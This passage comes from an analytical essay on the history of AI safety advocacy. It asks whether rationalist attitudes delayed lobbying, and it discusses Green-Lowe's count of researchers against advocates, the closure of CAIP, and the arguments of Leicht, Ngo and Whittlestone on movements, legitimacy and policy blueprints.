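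If the attitudes had been the main obstacle, advocacy should have flourished once they weakened. By 2025 MIRI had put policy ahead of research and Yudkowsky was calling for a treaty. Green-Lowe was the executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied Congress for strong AI safety laws. In a series of posts that year called *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he urged people worried about AI to shift money and staff from research to advocacy.

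Green-Lowe counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in American AI governance, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He sorted people by the job titles on organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles. He counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and communications directors and government relations staff as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups. He left out technical safety researchers, government employees, most professors and students, the 22 people at Epoch AI and his own staff of ten.

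Job titles only roughly indicate how people spend their time, so Green-Lowe adjusted his count by supposing that researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as good at it as professionals. This lowers the ratio from 3.6 to about 2.8. Counting his ten colleagues as advocates would have lowered the original figure to about 3.1. He did not publish his list of names, though he offered to show it to people with a good reason to see it. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* repeats Green-Lowe's figure without making a second count. No reasonable adjustment would put advocates in the majority, but the count covers only one country in 2025 and cannot show why the ratio was so high or what it had been in 2015.

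Green-Lowe thought the ratio was backwards because governance research does most of its good by making advocates more effective. A surveyor can be very useful to a thousand builders, but is almost useless to one. A simple model supports him. Suppose *a* advocates with the help of *r* researchers achieve

*a*(1 + *kr*),

where *k* is how much each researcher adds to every advocate's work. If there are *N* people in total, the best number of advocates is

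*a* = (*N* + 1/*k*) ÷ 2,

or all of them if research adds very little. This is always more than half of *N*, however useful research is. Even if advocates can achieve nothing without research, so that the result is proportional to *a* × *r*, an even split of Green-Lowe's 258 people would achieve about 48% more than the split he found.

Research can make advocacy more effective, but it may also show that advocates are asking for the wrong thing, a possibility the model leaves out. Hibbard's 2003 rule, for example, needed criticism much more than it needed lobbying. Green-Lowe answered that this work was done by 2025, and that several modest policies, such as outside audits and whistleblower protection, were clearly better than nothing. He may well have been right about 2025, but almost none of the research existed in 2010, so his argument gives little reason to think that the early community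 should have had more lobbyists than researchers.

Green-Lowe also had a stake in the answer, because his series began as an appeal for donations 30 days before CAIP expected to run out of money. CAIP did close that year. In about two years, its staff had held more than 400 meetings with congressional offices and persuaded three of them to improve draft bills. But it had hired too quickly, and two members of its founding team left early. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, whose author runs a think tank that does similar work, says that CAIP's strategy looked sound and that its author did not know why funders had turned CAIP down.

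The Survival and Flourishing Fund did support CAIP. The fund gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, an early donor to MIRI, and is closer to the rationalists than Open Philanthropy is. If a rationalist distaste for politics had been keeping money from advocacy, this fund should have been among the least likely to support it.

Advocacy was still short of money two years after the best-known rationalists had embraced it, and the caution of large funders is a likelier cause than the old attitudes. Someone who blames the attitudes could reply that they created habits that outlasted them. A field that has spent twenty years training researchers will have researchers to employ, and grant-makers who are better at judging papers than lobbying campaigns. That is plausible, but it makes the attitudes an indirect cause, alongside several more direct ones.

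### The people who did ask

Hibbard, Hughes and Musk called for regulation early, and Sherman raised the subject in Congress. None of them shared the early rationalists' aversion to politics and government. Their efforts support the charge of delay by showing that early advocacy was possible, but they achieved very little. Sherman got some words about superhuman AI into a law on nanotechnology, and not much came of the other appeals. Musk's failure is the most telling, because he had the money and fame that the Singularity Institute lacked.

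This is a weak test, because the people who made these appeals were each more or less alone, and none had staff who returned to the same offices every month with a draft. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites a study of door-to-door canvassing, one of the best methods of persuasion known, in which a ten-minute conversation moved people's attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. It concludes that a single half-hour with a minister's chief of staff will achieve almost nothing, and that officials have to hear the same thing many times from different people. If so, a few isolated appeals should be expected to fail, and their failure is little evidence about how an organised campaign would do.

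Organised campaigns are a better comparison. The opponents of killer robots quickly got a hearing but no treaty. CAIP, which started after ChatGPT had made AI famous, got hundreds of meetings and a few amendments. A similar group in 2015 would presumably have had fewer meetings and a colder reception, but it might still have found Sherman and given him a bill to introduce.

### How much earlier

The attitudes can reasonably be blamed for a delay of at most about seven years, from 2015 to 2022, because there was hardly any money for advocacy before 2015. The Singularity Institute had once struggled to pay Yudkowsky a subsistence salary, and a lobbyist would have cost more. After 2015 there was money. The $540,000 that Open Philanthropy spent on one report about testing military AI could have funded a very small Washington office for a year or two. One respondent to Ras1513 suggested that a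 donor should have spent up to $1 million, several years earlier, on five to ten readable books about AI and biological risks.

These attitudes probably did not cause all of the delay. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute asked governments to ban autonomous weapons but not to limit superintelligence. An aversion to politics can't explain that difference. The institute may have had no good policy to request on superintelligence, and it may also have wanted to stay on good terms with the researchers who had signed its letters.

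The people in Washington had begun a kind of advocacy before 2022, but they did not mention extinction much. According to the respondent who knew them, they tended to put the chance of extinction between 0.5% and 10%, while people around LessWrong often said 30% or more. The Washington group therefore cared more about policies that would be useful even if AI never threatened anyone's life. The respondent credited this network with some successes in keeping advanced chips from China. But no group was yet openly telling legislators that AI might kill everyone and asking for a law to prevent it.

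Without the attitudes, such a group would probably have appeared a few years sooner. A few LessWrong members were willing to lobby in 2013, and one later blamed the mind-killer slogan for keeping them out of politics for years. This evidence makes a delay likely but doesn't show that it was long. Respondents' memories of believing in the basement scenario suggest that the small-team expectation contributed more to the delay than either of the other attitudes. Someone who distrusts regulators can still campaign for a better law, and someone who avoids political arguments online can still write to a senator, but someone who expects a small team to build AI unexpectedly in a basement has no policy to ask for.

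### Whether an early start would have helped

Some respondents thought nothing had gone wrong. One disputed Ras1513's premise, arguing that communication had gone pretty well since ChatGPT. By mid-2023 leading researchers were worried, newspaper coverage was sympathetic and the British government was funding safety research. The respondent credited this to twenty years of groundwork by rationalists and effective altruists. The respondent from the Future of Humanity Institute added that people at the UN had read *The Precipice*, Ord's 2020 book on existential risk. On this view, the early community had been preparing the ground for advocacy all along by writing books and persuading experts.

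Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (February 2025) that that approach worked in 2023 because it shaped politicians' first impressions. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, knew that he needed to learn about AI, and the experts who could explain it also warned him about it. Britain soon set up an AI safety institute and hosted an international summit. By 2025, politicians thought they understood AI, and they could look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024. Republicans associated AI safety with President Biden, but Democrats did not care enough about it to defend it.

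If first impressions matter so much, advocates should have tried to make them before 2023. Politicians in 2015 knew even less about AI and had fewer reasons to distrust the people explaining it. But Leicht also warned that some policy victories do the winners more harm than good. If a clumsy state law drives away a few start-ups, opponents will blame the safety movement and bring it up in every later fight. Advocates who had won a bad law in 2016 might have had a bad reputation by 2023.

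He thought a change of name would not help, because officials would soon notice the same people making the same requests. *AI Safety Policy Won’t Go On Like This*, a reply on LessWrong, nevertheless welcomed his essay as a sign that people finally saw the need to reframe AI safety. Its author thought that outsiders heard only a message about how not to be killed, and that this message was hard to sell.

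Seven months later, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht objected to popular campaigns, mainly because useful AI policies keep changing and popular movements cannot change with them. People who had joined a movement to stop AI at the level of GPT-4, or to regulate models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, would by then have been defending a demand that no longer made sense. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see how many people were still dying. He argued that because nobody can see the risk of extinction fall, supporters of an AI safety movement would drift toward causes with more visible results, such as jobs or the environment.

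This objection is even stronger against an early movement. Hibbard's threshold from 2003 would now cover a single data-centre chip, and a movement that had spent twenty years fighting for it would look ridiculous. However, some requests, such as inspecting large computing centres, were good ideas in 2003 and still are. Leicht also wrote that AI safety had no single goal as ambitious as leaving the European Union, a goal that had united very different people in Britain. MIRI's proposal to halt work on superintelligence is at least that ambitious, and it does not need updating with every new model.

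Leicht also worried about existing public support. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a ban on state AI laws from a federal bill, and he thought they did so because they believed the public's opposition was genuine. If wealthy donors had been building a movement at the time, the industry could have dismissed the opposition as manufactured. Radical protesters sometimes help moderates by making them look reasonable, but only when people can tell the two apart, which is difficult when the same donors pay for both. This is a serious problem for any movement that starts with a foundation grant, but less so for one that starts with its members.

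Supporters of an AI safety movement want it to include real constituencies. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* recommended going to town halls, unions and churches and talking to people as equals. Transformer reported that the AI safety community had long feared that ordinary concerns, such as jobs and surveillance, would draw attention away from extinction, and suggested that these concerns might instead be the way to get extinction onto the agenda. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* was more doubtful, since Hollywood writers on strike, neighbours protesting against a data centre and researchers writing about the singularity have little in common. Leicht's alternative was narrow groups, each speaking for people with a particular interest, such as artists or the young. He and the movement's supporters therefore disagree mainly about whether to unite these constituencies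 under the name of AI safety.

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024) called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking". He meant that its members tended to raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, recruit students, and favour people who shared their worries when hiring, not that they were selfish. He warned that outsiders cannot read motives, so they resist anyone who seems to be gathering power. He mentioned conspiratorial news stories and a new movement in favour of faster, open AI as examples of the backlash.

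Ngo's remedy was to seek more legitimacy, for instance by informing the public, and to care more about whether officials are competent than whether they already agree. So his argument counts mainly against quiet influence. Ras1513 had imagined placing people in policy jobs "like sleeper cell agents", which would have made a damaging news story if a journalist had discovered it in 2023. A group that openly asked Congress for a law would have faced much less of that risk. Ngo's later essay adds that earnest people can bring about the opposite of what they want. He thought alignment researchers had done this by helping to build the leading AI companies. Early advocates could have done it by convincing a government that it should race to build AI.

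A LessWrong member who later reviewed Ngo's 2024 essay gave it a score of zero. The reviewer thought America's electoral system made it hard to keep any prominent issue from becoming partisan, however cooperative the advocates were. If so, the quiet years before 2022 were the best chance to discuss AI laws without party loyalties interfering.

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* answers the fear of backfiring by pointing out that AI policy is already partisan and the existing rules are already flawed. This is a fair reply in 2026, but it would not have worked in 2010, when advocacy could still have caused those problems. The same post counts 40 members of Congress who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023, and gives a doubling time of about 5.5 months. Growth from five to 40 in three and a half years would mean doubling about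 every 14 months, so the faster rate can only describe part of the period. Most of the growth came after ChatGPT, which suggests that events persuaded more politicians than earlier advocacy could have.

Governments can also lose interest in AI safety. Whittlestone, an adviser to the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, discussed this problem in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*. She contrasted Britain's November 2023 AI Safety Summit with the Paris summit of early 2025, where Vice President JD Vance said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." She recommended arguing for AI safety, looking for policies that genuinely serve other goals too, and preparing plans for the next time politicians become interested.

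Policy blueprints would have been the safest thing to work on before 2022. An unpublished draft law doesn't provoke a backlash, divide the parties or start a race, and advocates can revise it when the technology changes. Leicht's objections to popular movements and Ngo's to gathering power hardly apply to it. Drafting one would not have required anyone to argue about politics on LessWrong. When Sunak and others began asking for advice in 2023, advocates could have given them something more specific than a warning.
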